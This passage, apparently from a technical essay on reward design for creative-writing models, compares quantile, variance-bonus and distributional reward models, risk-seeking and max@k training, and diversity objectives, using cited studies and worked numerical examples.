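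A quantile can change abruptly with q. S scores 1 at any q up to 0.8 and 9 at any q above it, so a small change in q near 0.8 can determine whether its fans affect its score. The top-quarter average varies more smoothly as the developer changes the group's size. S beats A only if the group is smaller than 32% of readers. With the top third, A scores 6 and S scores 5.8.

The threshold share is the easiest to explain to raters, but it treats an 8 like a 1. It also depends heavily on the threshold: if c is 6 instead of 9, A wins with a share of 100%. If B's detractors disliked it even more, none of the three rewards based on enthusiasts would change, but a reward with a large variance bonus would rise, which encourages provocation.

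If ratings follow a bell curve, the variance bonus and the upper-quantile rewards are equivalent. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, write the quantile as

mean + Φ⁻¹(q) × SD

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the number of SDs above the mean at which a bell curve reaches the share q. The 75th percentile corresponds to a λ of 0.67 and the 90th to 1.28. The top-quarter average corresponds to 1.27.

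Ratings of polarizing works don't follow a bell curve. For S, the formula gives a 75th percentile of 4.8 when the real one is 1, and a 90th percentile of 6.7 when the real one is 9. A reward model that predicts only a mean and an SD will therefore misjudge the works that an upper-quantile reward is meant to find.

### Distributional preference learning

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, predicts a range of values for each text but still learns from ordinary comparisons.

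The mean-and-variance version works in three steps:

1. A language model reads a text and outputs two numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.
2. For a pair of texts, the method treats each text's values as a bell curve. It calculates the chance that a random value for a exceeds a random value for b, which is Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)).
3. If a rater chose a, the loss is minus the logarithm of that chance. Training adjusts both outputs to lower it.

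Suppose the predicted means are 7 for a and 6 for b. If both SDs are 0.5, the model predicts a 92% chance that a wins, and the loss is 0.08 if a wins and 2.54 if b wins. If both SDs are 3, the predicted chance is 59%, and the two losses are 0.52 and 0.90. The larger SDs give a lower average loss whenever a wins less than about 79% of the time. However, moving the means closer together would explain b's wins equally well. Only the results of comparing a, b and similar texts with other rivals can distinguish the two explanations.

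The categorical version doesn't assume a bell curve. It divides the scale into evenly spaced levels (ten in the experiments) and predicts a probability for each. The chance that a beats b is

Σ p(i | a) × p(j | b) × w(i, j)

summed over every pair of levels, where w is 1 if level i is higher than j, 1/2 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the chance of the rater's choice. This version can represent two camps of readers. If it puts 40% of B's probability at 10 and 60% at 4, and all of A's at 6, it correctly predicts that B wins 40% of the time.

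But this loss depends only on the order of the levels. If the model put B's upper group at 7 instead of 10, it would make the same prediction about A. The distance between levels is an assumption, so this version can't fully recover how much B's fans love it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also define a measure of how much disagreement the text leaves unexplained:

r² = variance of the predicted means / (variance of the predicted means + average predicted variance)

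With perfect predictions for A, B and S, the variance of the means would be 2.9 and the average variance within a work would be 6.3. That gives an r² of 0.32, so differences between the works would explain 32% of the variation and differences between readers would explain the other 68%.

They tested the measure on pairs of chatbot answers that raters had judged either for helpfulness or for harmlessness, without telling the model which:

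| Training data | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the extra conflict in the combined data, but the researchers had partly created that conflict. In the original dataset, the user's request usually revealed which standard the raters had used, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the pairs by the opposite standard. The experiment shows that the method can detect two conflicting instructions, which may be easier than detecting many overlapping tastes in fiction.

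The two versions also gave quite different values for the same data, so an r² of 0.6 has no fixed meaning. The values may differ partly because the team stabilized the categorical version with a small bonus for spreading out its probabilities. A developer who rewarded predicted spread would partly be rewarding the effect of that bonus.

Siththaranjan and colleagues used the predicted range to avoid risk. When they scored answers at the 0.01 quantile, the share of cases in which the categorical model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one fell from 32.1% to 13.4%. With an upper quantile, a wide predicted range would raise a text's score instead of lowering it.

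### Can these models recognize divisive text?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested whether reward models could identify divisive pairs of chatbot answers, in which each answer had strong supporters. Each score below is the chance that a model ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random non-divisive pair, so guessing would score 0.50. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are datasets of human judgments.

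| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on every rater's label | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, original loss | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, revised loss | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Predicted share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 | – | 0.65 |

The distributional models did better, but even 0.65 is modest. The original loss also made the model poor at the usual task of identifying the preferred answer, which it did only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 66% and 68% for the revised version.

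Part of the revision corrects an assumption in the original formula, which treats a reader's opinions of two texts as unrelated. In reality, someone who loves one experimental story will often love another. Zhang and colleagues replace the denominator with

√(σ(a)² + σ(b)² − 2ρ × σ(a) × σ(b))

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of opinions. Suppose two experimental stories have means of 7 and 6 and SDs of 3. If ρ is 0.9, 77% of readers prefer the first. A model that assumed no correlation would need SDs of only 0.95 to explain that result, so it would conclude that both stories were fairly uncontroversial. The revised loss also uses raters' reports of whether their preference was slight or strong.

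A model that recognized disagreement perfectly could still reward the wrong kind of disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of divided pairs, aesthetic taste contributed to the disagreement in 14% of those from MultiPref and 22% of those from HelpSteer2. Length contributed in 38% and 44%, and errors in 14% and 24%. A spread reward trained on such data might mostly encourage answers whose length people disagree about.

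### Predicting quantiles directly

A reward model can also learn a quantile without assuming any particular shape. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, used a loss that penalizes guesses that are too low and too high by different amounts:

- q × (r − guess) if the rating is at or above the guess
- (1 − q) × (guess − r) if the rating is below it

When q is 0.9, the loss for guessing a point too low is nine times the loss for guessing a point too high. For B, a guess of 4 has an average loss of 2.16 and a guess of 10 has 0.36, so training would settle on 10.

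Dorka's model predicted 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness. A second network weighted the attributes to give an overall range. This method needs numerical scores, because a comparison doesn't give either text a score. It also needs separate scores from people who disagree, but Dorka left training on raw, conflicting annotations to future work. When each text has only one score, a wide predicted range may just mean that similar texts received different scores.

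In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out further problems with this approach. Predicted quantiles can cross, so that a text's 90th percentile is below its 85th. Predictions for extreme quantiles, including the one an upper-quantile reward depends on, also tend to be unstable.

Their own model uses the same technique as image generators. It starts with random numbers and removes noise in small steps, guided by the text, until it has a set of scores. Repeating this 32 times produces 32 simulated sets of scores, from which a developer could calculate any of the four rewards. The predictions can also have several peaks, which are needed to represent a polarizing work.

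Wang and colleagues compared the predictions with repeated human ratings of answers in HelpSteer2. The model predicted more than one peak for 37.6% of answers whose helpfulness ratings were within a point of each other, and for 63.2% of answers that received both low and high ratings.

The trend is encouraging, but there may be many false alarms. Only 24% of answers in the dataset had both low and high ratings, while 57% had ratings within a point of each other. If the answers in the test had the same proportions, only about a third of the multi-peaked predictions were for answers with both low and high ratings, and nearly half were for answers whose raters almost agreed. Some of that last group may still be divisive, since each answer had only three to five raters, too few to reliably reveal a split.

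Wang and colleagues also used the spread to avoid risk, by scoring answers at the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations. B would then score 5.2 and fall behind A. In their tests of correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness, this scoring method improved selection by less than 0.4 percentage points. Fang and colleagues likewise found that lower quantiles selected better answers. But the final judge in that experiment was another reward model that gave each answer a single score, so no minority of enthusiasts could affect the result. A developer can't tell from either finding whether an upper quantile would select better stories.

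### What should raters be asked?

Anonymous comparisons are the cheapest data to collect, but they don't determine the scale. Fang and colleagues prove that a mean-and-variance model makes the same predictions if every mean and SD is multiplied by the same number, or if every mean shifts by the same amount. Neither change affects the ranking under a variance bonus. But a threshold share needs a fixed scale, because "9 or more" is meaningless without one.

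They solve this by adding two yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Let z₁ and z₂ be Φ⁻¹ of the shares who say yes, and t₁ and t₂ the two bars. Then

SD = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

mean = t₁ + SD × z₁

If 80% of readers would give a story at least 4 and 30% would give it at least 8, the standard deviation is 2.9 and the mean is 6.5. If the shares are 95% and 5%, the standard deviation is 1.2 and the mean is 6.

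The formula still assumes a bell curve, and it fails for B. If the bars are 5 and 9, the same 40% of readers clear both, so the two z values are equal and the formula divides by zero. A developer can avoid this by using the answers directly, since the share who clear the high bar is already the threshold share. But the answers would have to come from readers, and Fang and colleagues generated theirs with another reward model or with AI judges from DeepSeek.

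Another option is to ask how much better one text is than another. For *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, five people gave more than 25,000 judgments of how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another. They reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer than choosing between the answers. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. The first model had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of data used in the test, but the result still suggests that choices leave out a lot of information about intensity. However, five people are too few to show how a readership divides.

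If developers record who made each choice, they can also estimate each rater's taste. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modeling, which learns a few shared scoring functions and gives each rater a personal set of weights. Suppose a story scores 2 for suspense and 9 for strangeness. A reader who weights suspense at 0.8 and strangeness at 0.2 would value it at 3.4, while a reader with those weights reversed would value it at 7.6. By calculating this score for every known rater, a developer could estimate how many would love a new story.

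Knowing who made each comparison doesn't remove the need for ratings. Suppose A is the first choice of 48% of readers, B of 40% and S of 12%. A comes first because those 48% like neither B nor S, even though they only give A a 6. Their comparisons show that A is their favorite of the three, but only a rating or a question about an absolute standard can show that none of the three excited them.

### How many readers does each story need?

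Jiang and colleagues note that preference datasets typically have few labels per item, and cite one with three labels as an example. The top quarter of three raters is less than one person, and even with the 25 raters per answer that they collected, it is only about six.

For the threshold share, the calculation is simple. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of an estimated share as

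p × (1 − p) / m

where p is the true share and m is the number of raters. The typical error is the square root of this. The table uses S, which 20% of readers love. The last column shows the top-quarter average if the number of fans in the sample is one standard deviation below or above what the developer should expect.

| Readers | People in top quarter | Typical error in share of fans | Typical error in mean | Top-quarter average (true value 7.4) |
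|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 8 points | 0.64 | 5.0 to 9.0 |
| 100 | 25 | 4 points | 0.32 | 6.1 to 8.7 |
| 400 | 100 | 2 points | 0.16 | 6.8 to 8.0 |

With 25 readers, S could easily come out below A or almost level with B. The top-quarter average is much less reliable than the mean here because it depends on whether the sample happens to include enough fans to fill the top group.

A reward model can combine information from similar texts, so not every training story needs hundreds of readers. The developer can train the model on individual ratings with the loss −log p(r | text), where p(r | text) is the predicted share of readers who give the text the rating r. For B, the average loss is lowest when the model predicts 40% for a rating of 10 and 60% for a rating of 4. The developer then calculates the reward from the predicted shares.

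A developer could train on 100,000 ratings, five for each of 20,000 stories. A separate test set of 200 stories, each rated by 100 readers, would require another 20,000 ratings and let the developer check whether the predicted shares match the real ones.

### Removing noise from the top ratings

Noise makes the most enthusiastic readers look more enthusiastic than they are. Suppose everyone's real opinion of a dull story is a 6, but careless answers give its ratings an SD of 1.5. The top quarter of ratings will average about 7.9. The top quarter will also average about 7.9 for a second story that has the same mean and SD but whose spread comes entirely from differences in taste.

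Asking the same readers to rate the stories again separates the two. The dull story's apparent fans will give it an average of 6 the second time, while the other story's fans will still average 7.9. A developer should therefore use the first ratings to identify the top quarter and the second ratings to calculate their average. When a story's spread comes from both taste and noise, this slightly underestimates its real fans' enthusiasm, because noise in the first ratings will have kept some of them out of the top quarter.

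For a variance bonus, the developer can subtract the noise instead:

taste SD = √(total SD² − noise SD²)

If the total SD is 1.8 and the noise SD, estimated from repeated ratings, is 1, the taste SD is about 1.5. This assumes the developer has already removed differences in how leniently readers rate overall.

### Is the predicted spread really taste?

A reward model can predict a wide range of scores for a text because readers disagree about it or because the model is uncertain about its quality. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend their method to measure only disagreement and other hidden influences on raters' choices, but with limited data, the predicted range can also reflect the model's uncertainty.

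Ratings split between 9 and 3 can come from differences in quality as well as differences in taste. If a developer collects one rating for each of a hundred stories that a reward model can't tell apart, the model will predict ratings clustered around 9 and 3 for each story, whether half the stories are good and half are bad or every story divides its readers.

Having a second reader rate each story would reveal the difference. More simulated ratings from a model like Wang and colleagues' wouldn't help, because they only estimate the model's own prediction more precisely. Training several reward models and checking whether they agree can expose some kinds of uncertainty, but if they all learned from one rating per story, they could all make this mistake.

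Before using predicted spread as a reward, a developer could test it on new stories with similar predicted means, half with wide predicted ranges and half with narrow ones. At least 100 readers would rate each story, and some would rate it again a week later. If the wide ranges reflect differences in taste, the stories with wide ranges should have more readers who love them both times. If readers mostly agree about each story, but some stories are rated much higher than others, the wide ranges reflected only the reward model's uncertainty about quality.

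## What happens when a model is trained to seek risk?

Rewarding stories for having enthusiastic readers changes each story's score. A developer can instead keep an ordinary score and train the model with a risk-seeking objective, which gives more weight to its best stories than to its average ones. Either method can focus on a "top quarter", which means a quarter of the readers in the first method and a quarter of the model's stories in the second.

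### The best stories or the keenest readers?

Take the safe story A (6 from everyone), the divisive story B (10 from 40% of readers, 4 from the rest) and the shocking story S (9 from 20%, 1 from the rest). Suppose a model can write any of the three at will. The table shows which one it would learn to write:

| Score for each story | Goal: highest average score | Goal: highest score among several drafts |
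|---|---|---|
| Borda count | A | A |
| Average of the keenest quarter of readers | B | B |

A has the highest Borda count, so a model that always writes A gets both the highest possible average score and the highest possible score for its best draft. A model trained to seek risk across drafts therefore still writes the consensus story, and only a different choice of score could change that here.

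The goal of training starts to matter when a model can't control how well a story turns out. Suppose conventional plots score like the earlier safe model (mean 6, SD 0.5) and ambitious plots like the risky one (mean 5, SD 1.5). Ordinary training favors the conventional plot because its mean is higher. If only the top 10% of drafts count, the ambitious plot scores higher, averaging 7.6 to the conventional plot's 6.9. But if the scores come from a pooled reward model, the ambitious plot's advantage comes from occasionally producing a story with wide appeal. Counting only the top drafts gives no more influence to the few readers who might love one of its low-scoring stories.

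### Training on the top fraction

Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019) introduced the risk-seeking policy gradient in *Deep symbolic regression*. They trained a model to find mathematical formulas that fit a dataset. The quality of the average attempt doesn't matter in such a search, because one correct formula is enough.

Their objective is

J = average reward of outputs with R ≥ R(ε)

where R(ε) is the reward that separates the top share ε of the model's outputs from the rest. Each round of training has four steps:

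1. The model writes a batch of outputs.
2. A program scores each one.
3. The program finds the threshold for the top share and ignores everything below it.
4. Training makes each remaining output more likely, in proportion to its score minus the threshold.

Suppose ten drafts score 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and training keeps the top three. If the threshold is 7, those three drafts get weights of 0, 1 and 2. The draft that scored 3 has no more effect than those that scored 6, so the model gets no extra penalty for a terrible failure. If ε, the fraction of drafts kept, is 10%, a model that writes a perfect story one time in five and nonsense the rest of the time gets the maximum score.

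Petersen and colleagues tested the method on 12 standard formulas, with 100 runs for each. It recovered the exact formula in 83.6% of runs, compared with 46.7% for an otherwise similar system that maximized average reward. For a sum of the first six powers of x, it succeeded in 100% of runs and the other system in 1%. When the target was the square root of x, the system that maximized average reward ended with a higher average, but the risk-seeking one had better top outputs and found a better formula overall.

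The method also still worked for one formula when Petersen and colleagues added random noise to the rewards. This is less reassuring for stories, because a reward model may overrate the same style every time instead of making random errors.

### Training on the best of k drafts

A closely related goal is max@k, the expected reward of the best of k outputs. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this becomes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k outputs succeeds.

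Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give an unbiased way to estimate max@k from n drafts. With the scores in ascending order, g(1) to g(n), the estimate is

Σ C(i − 1, k − 1) × g(i) / C(n, k), summed from i = k to n

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Draft i is the best of a group whenever the other k − 1 drafts come from the i − 1 below it, and the formula counts those groups. For drafts that score 2, 5, 6 and 9, there are six possible pairs. The 5 is the best of one pair, the 6 of two and the 9 of three, so the estimate of max@2 is (5 + 12 + 27) / 6, or 7.3.

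Training also needs to know how much credit each draft deserves. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, use the average best score in groups that include the draft minus the average best score in groups that leave it out. For the same four drafts:

| Draft's score | Credit when maximizing the average | Credit when maximizing the best of two |
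|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.5 | −1.33 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −1.33 |
| 6 | +0.5 | −0.67 |
| 9 | +3.5 | +3.33 |

The draft that scored 6 is better than average, but max@2 training makes it less likely. A decent draft adds little to a pair when the other draft is probably better. Training also treats the drafts that scored 2 and 5 alike, since neither improves on the 6 or the 9.

The credits in the last column add up to zero, which some earlier methods didn't ensure. Takashiro and colleagues report that this correction cut the variance of the training signal by 77.4% on one model. It also raised average pass@256 across five mathematics benchmarks by 2.4% for that model and 5.2% for another.

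Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, show the trade-off on programming problems, where the score is the share of tests that a program passes. They also adapted the estimate so that a model can learn several times from the same drafts, although its probabilities change a little after each update. The table gives their results on CodeContests after one pass through the training problems:

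| Training | Score with one attempt | Best score in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.710 |
| Average reward | 0.401 | 0.701 |
| max@k | 0.370 | 0.718 |

Ordinary training improved the typical attempt but slightly lowered the best of 128. Training on max@k improved the typical attempt less but did not lower the best of 128. The differences in the last column are small, though. On another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, four passes of ordinary training reached 0.627, above the 0.616 that Bagirov and colleagues got from one pass of their method.

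A developer can combine many values of k instead of choosing one. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up pass@1, pass@2 and so on, weighting each by 1/k. As more terms are added, training on this sum approaches training on the logarithm of p, the model's chance of success. Raising p from 1% to 2% then counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, so rare successes have a strong influence from the start.

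When stories are rated on a ten-point scale, many drafts will tie, a technical problem that mostly doesn't arise with test scores. *RSPO* (2025), which presents another method for max@k, warns that a convenient approximation can be badly wrong when scores tie and derives a separate estimator for that case.

A larger problem is that a reward model's score is only an estimate of whether a story works, whereas tests can show whether a program does. At the correlation of 0.33 that Jiang and colleagues found, a top-scoring draft's lead in readers' ratings would be only about a third of its lead in reward score, with both measured in standard deviations. Yet training on the best of k gives most of the credit to top-scoring drafts.

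Max@k also doesn't directly reward variety. A model that writes the top-scoring story every time gets the highest possible max@k for any k. But the method does reduce the pressure to repeat that story, because a model that writes a successful story half the time already has a 99.6% chance of at least one success in eight drafts. It gains almost nothing by writing that story more often.

### Rewarding texts for being different

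Some methods reward variety directly. DARLING, introduced in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), rewards each answer with its quality score multiplied by the share of the other answers to the same prompt that differ from it. A classifier trained on human judgments determines whether two answers say essentially the same thing.

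Their example is a set of four jokes about programming. Two rely on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two each use a different idea. Each bug joke differs from two of the other three jokes, so its quality score is multiplied by two thirds, while the other two jokes keep their full scores. A bug joke with a quality of 6 would score 4, less than a joke with a unique idea and a quality of 5.

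The team trained two of Meta's Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real users. The results include an Elo rating for creative writing, which comes from comparisons between models, and the number of distinct answers on a test called NoveltyBench:

| Model and training | Creative writing rating | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, before | 636 | 5.28 |
| Smaller model, quality only | 659 | 2.08 |
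| Smaller model, DARLING | 905 | 5.49 |
| Larger model, before | 737 | 2.95 |
| Larger model, quality only | 1261 | 2.31 |
| Larger model, DARLING | 1531 | 4.26 |

DARLING improved both measures for both model sizes. Li and colleagues think that rewarding difference helped quality because the models explored more during training. The smaller model's writing did especially well on "Interesting and Original" and "Avoids Cliche". But Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the stories, so the ratings don't show how human readers would divide over them.

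Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, applied a similar idea to DPO, using pairs of chosen and rejected stories. They multiplied the loss for each pair by a weight, δ, that measures how much the chosen story differs from the other stories for its prompt:

L = −δ × log σ(β × (change for the chosen story − change for the rejected story))

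"Change" here means the logarithm of the ratio of the story's probability under the model in training to its probability under the starting model. The weights average 1 for each prompt. A chosen story with a δ of 2 has four times the influence of one with a δ of 0.5, and the most typical story has no influence when it is chosen.

The stories and upvotes came from r/WritingPrompts. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, the method made stories 23% more diverse and lowered their quality score by 5%. That score came from a reward model trained on upvotes.

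Five of the researchers also compared sets of four stories without knowing which model wrote them:

| Comparison | Set with the best story | More diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| New method against GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| New method against ordinary DPO | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

The 50% to 34% result could be due to chance. The judges also read summaries, so they were comparing plots more than prose. Still, asking which set contained the best story made sense for this purpose, because one excellent story can make up for three weak ones.

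With at most four stories per prompt, the weighting noticeably reduced quality, probably because many pairs had a weight of zero. Chung and colleagues largely fixed this by setting a minimum weight of 0.1 or by using better winning stories, though diversity fell somewhat.

Other methods judge a whole group of texts at once. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, use a determinantal point process, which in its standard form treats each text as a direction in space and measures the volume the group spans. For two texts with a similarity of c, the squared volume is 1 − c², so it falls from 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5 to 0.19 at 0.9. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) trains on preferences between groups instead of single texts, and reports better fiction than with the usual one-to-one comparisons.

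In theory, a bonus for difference can prevent collapse entirely. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar prove that a suitable bonus leads training to a single stable mix of outputs. Whether those outputs differ in ways readers care about depends on how difference is measured. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories' emotional arcs and types of opening still became less varied after training meant to preserve diversity.

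GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) raise another objection in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a good output scores 1 and a bad one scores 0, and the reward is then multiplied by how much the model's outputs differ. A model that always writes the same good output scores 0, while one that writes a good output half the time and a bad one otherwise averages 0.25. The bonus therefore ranks the worse model higher, although a model with two different good outputs would score higher than either.

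The DARLING formula also rewards a text for differing from others in its batch, whether or not readers disagree about it. In a batch of three copies of A and one B, the formula cuts A's Borda count from 0.70 to 0.23 and leaves B's at 0.64. B now wins, but only because it is unusual. An equally unusual story with the same pooled score would do just as well, even if every reader found it mediocre.

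### Training for many reward functions at once

GX-Chen and colleagues avoid measuring difference between texts. Instead of one reward function, they use a whole distribution of them. For fiction, each function could stand for one reader's taste. Their objective is

J = average over reward functions R of the expected value of max(R(y₁), …, R(yₙ))

where y₁ to yₙ are independent outputs from the model. In other words, a random reader looks at n drafts, and the model earns that reader's rating of their favorite.

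Suppose 60% of readers want a ghost story and 40% want a heist story. A reader is worth 1 if at least one draft is the kind they want and 0 otherwise. If the model writes a ghost story with probability p, two drafts earn

0.6 × (1 − (1 − p)²) + 0.4 × (1 − p²)

Always writing ghost stories earns 0.60, because a second ghost story doesn't help readers who want a heist. The best choice is p = 0.6, which earns 0.76. At that point, slightly raising the chance of either story would help one group as much as it hurt the other.

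With more drafts, the best mix becomes more even. For two groups with shares a and b, the best probability for the first group's story is

1 / (1 + (b/a)^(1/(n − 1)))

With four drafts, the model should write ghost stories 53% of the time. With one draft, it should always write them, as it would under ordinary training.

A small audience may get none of the output unless each set contains several drafts. If three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of readers, the best split of the output among them is 67%, 33% and 0% with two drafts, and 51%, 38% and 11% with four. A developer who wants stories for a cult audience would therefore have to train with larger sets of drafts.

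These results assume that each group likes one kind of story and values everything else at zero. Unlike the pooled score, this objective depends on how strongly each group prefers its favorite, which varies in real ratings. Suppose the ghost fans rate their favorite only 2 points above the heist story, while the heist fans rate theirs 6 points above the ghost story. The groups' weights become 0.6 × 2 and 0.4 × 6, or 1.2 and 2.4. With two drafts, the model should then write heist stories two thirds of the time.

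During training, each reward function gives credit only to the draft it scores highest, and the credit equals that draft's lead over the runner-up. The program then averages each draft's credit over all the functions. If a function scores three drafts 9, 6 and 2, the first draft gets 3 points from that function and the others get none.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested the method on two opposed preferences. A small model wrote whole numbers. One reward function favored all odd numbers if the last number in the prompt was odd, and all even numbers if it was even. The other favored the reverse. The two rewards averaged to zero for every output, so the model learned nothing from ordinary training. With the new method, it learned to produce both kinds of answer.

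In a larger test, Google's Gemma 2 2B was trained to solve mathematics problems with four reward functions, each of which rewarded only correct answers within a certain range of lengths. Ordinary training mostly produced answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. The new method produced answers in all four ranges with no loss of accuracy. However, the long answer shown in the paper repeats the same steps and then adds general remarks about complex numbers as padding. A story generator might satisfy its reward functions just as superficially, by adding a ghost to an otherwise identical plot.

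The last test used a panel of eight judges, in which six, three or only one had the right answer. The new method coped better with the wrong judges than ordinary training or two cautious methods that penalize disagreement. But these judges disagreed because some were mistaken, whereas readers may disagree because they like different things, and the objective treats both kinds of disagreement the same way. If some of the reward functions are faulty models of readers, the generator will write stories to suit tastes that no reader has.

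### A set of stories with a favorite for everyone

If a reader will see k stories, the natural goal is to choose the whole set so that each reader's favorite is as good as possible:

V(y₁, …, yₖ) = average over readers of their highest rating among the k stories

Suppose half the readers are ghost fans, who rate a ghost story 10 and a heist story 2, and the other half are heist fans with the opposite ratings. Everyone gives a generic adventure a 7.

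| Stories | Ghost fans' favorite | Heist fans' favorite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ghost story | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| One generic story | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Two generic stories | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Two ghost stories | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| One ghost story, one generic | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |
| One ghost story, one heist | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Rewarding each story's mean rating leads the model to write the generic story every time. If the reward instead counts only the quarter of readers who like a story most, the scores for the ghost and heist stories are both 10. But if heist fans gave their favorite a 9.9, strong training on this reward would produce almost nothing but ghost stories. That would serve ghost fans very well, but heist fans would rate those stories a 2. Of the three goals, only the set-level one rewards the model for writing both kinds of story.

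Independent drafts can't quite achieve this, because the model might write two ghost stories by chance. Under the objective of GX-Chen and colleagues, the best mix for two drafts is 37.5% ghost stories, 37.5% heist stories and 25% generic ones, which scores 8.1. The generic stories reduce the chance that a reader gets nothing they like. With four drafts, the best mix has only about 8% generic stories and scores 9.5.

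A model that writes its second story after seeing the first can avoid duplicates and reach 10. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a set of candidates this way. Each candidate gets several scores, which are combined into a total using many random weightings. The best candidate's total is taken under each weighting, and the reward for the set is the average of these best totals.

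Suppose stories are scored for suspense and strangeness. One story gets 9 and 2, another gets 2 and 9, and a third gets 6 and 6. If every weighting of the two scores is equally likely, the balanced story is the best single choice, averaging 6 while the others average 5.5. But the two specialized stories make the best pair, averaging 7.25 when only the higher-scoring story counts under each weighting. A developer could replace the random weightings with ones fitted to real readers, since few people may care only about strangeness.

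GX-Chen and colleagues point out that writing the candidates one after another requires the model to follow a strict format and produce very long outputs. The method also gives one reward to the whole set, so the reward can't be traced to a particular story.

A developer could also leave the model unchanged and choose a good set from a large pool of drafts. One shortcut is to pick the best single story and then keep adding whichever one improves the set most. In the example, this picks the generic story first and a fan favorite second, so the pair scores 8.5 instead of 10. If the pool is small, the developer can avoid this mistake by checking every pair.

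The set-level goal doesn't count how much readers dislike the stories they don't choose. With only A and B in the set, readers' ratings of their favorite story average 7.6. Adding S raises the average to 7.96, because the 12% of readers who like only S now have a story they'd rate 9. The 80% of readers who give S the lowest possible rating don't lower the average. Leaving out their dislike is fine when people can easily skip a story, but the formula doesn't account for readers who have to read a bad one first.

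### An experiment with readers

None of these experiments trains a creative model on an upper quantile of scores across readers. DARLING and the diversity-weighted method for fiction both measure quality with a single score, and the tests with several reward functions use numbers and mathematics.

A direct test would train four versions of one story model. All of them would use the same predictions of how a large group of known readers would rate each draft:

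| Version | What training rewards | What theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The mean predicted rating of each story | Few stories that readers hate, and little variety |
| Best draft | The highest mean rating among four stories | A better top story, but not necessarily more devoted fans |
| Keenest readers | The average of the top quarter of predicted ratings for each story | More 9s and 10s, perhaps all for one kind of story |
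| Best set | Each reader's highest predicted rating among four stories | The highest-rated favorites, across several kinds of story |

The versions should be trained for the same number of steps and end equally far from the starting model. Otherwise, one might look more adventurous only because its training was weaker. Readers whose ratings were not used in training would then read four stories from one version, rate each, and rate their favorite again a week later.

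The researchers would compare the mean rating, the share of 9s and 10s, each reader's rating of their favorite, and the share of 1s and 2s. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of 9s and 10s from 10% to 15%, they would need about 700 independent ratings per version. In practice they would need more, because ratings by the same reader or of the same story tend to be similar.

A fifth version would help show whether the reward reflected real enthusiasm. The researchers would use the same top-quarter averages but first shuffle them among stories with similar predicted means. If the "keenest readers" version won no more devoted fans than this one, its predictions of who would love a story would not have helped.

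## When does rewarding disagreement produce provocation?

A story can divide readers more sharply because its fans love it more or because everyone else hates it more. Rewarding the spread in ratings can encourage either. The second is often easier to achieve, since one cruel or insulting scene can lower a reader's rating from 4 to 1.

### How hatred can raise the reward

Suppose a share p of readers rate a work H and the rest rate it L. The variance bonus, mean + λ × SD, then comes to

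reward = pH + (1 − p)L + λ × (H − L) × √(p × (1 − p))

If L drops by one point, the mean falls by 1 − p and the SD rises by √(p × (1 − p)). The reward therefore goes up whenever

λ > √((1 − p) / p)

| Share of readers who are fans | λ above which more hatred pays |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.00 |
| 20% | 2.00 |
| 40% | 1.22 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.33 |

The divisive work B gets a 10 from 40% of readers and a 4 from the other 60%. If its detractors come to hate it and give it a 1, the mean falls from 6.4 to 4.6 and the SD rises from 2.9 to 4.4. With λ at 1, the reward falls from 9.3 to 9.0. With λ at 2, it rises from 12.3 to 13.4, even though nobody likes the work any better.

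Any positive λ can reward provocation for some works, because the threshold falls as a work gains fans. At λ = 0.5, a story that 90% of readers love gets a higher reward if the other 10% hate it. At λ = 2, winning over more readers lowers the reward once about 72% are fans.

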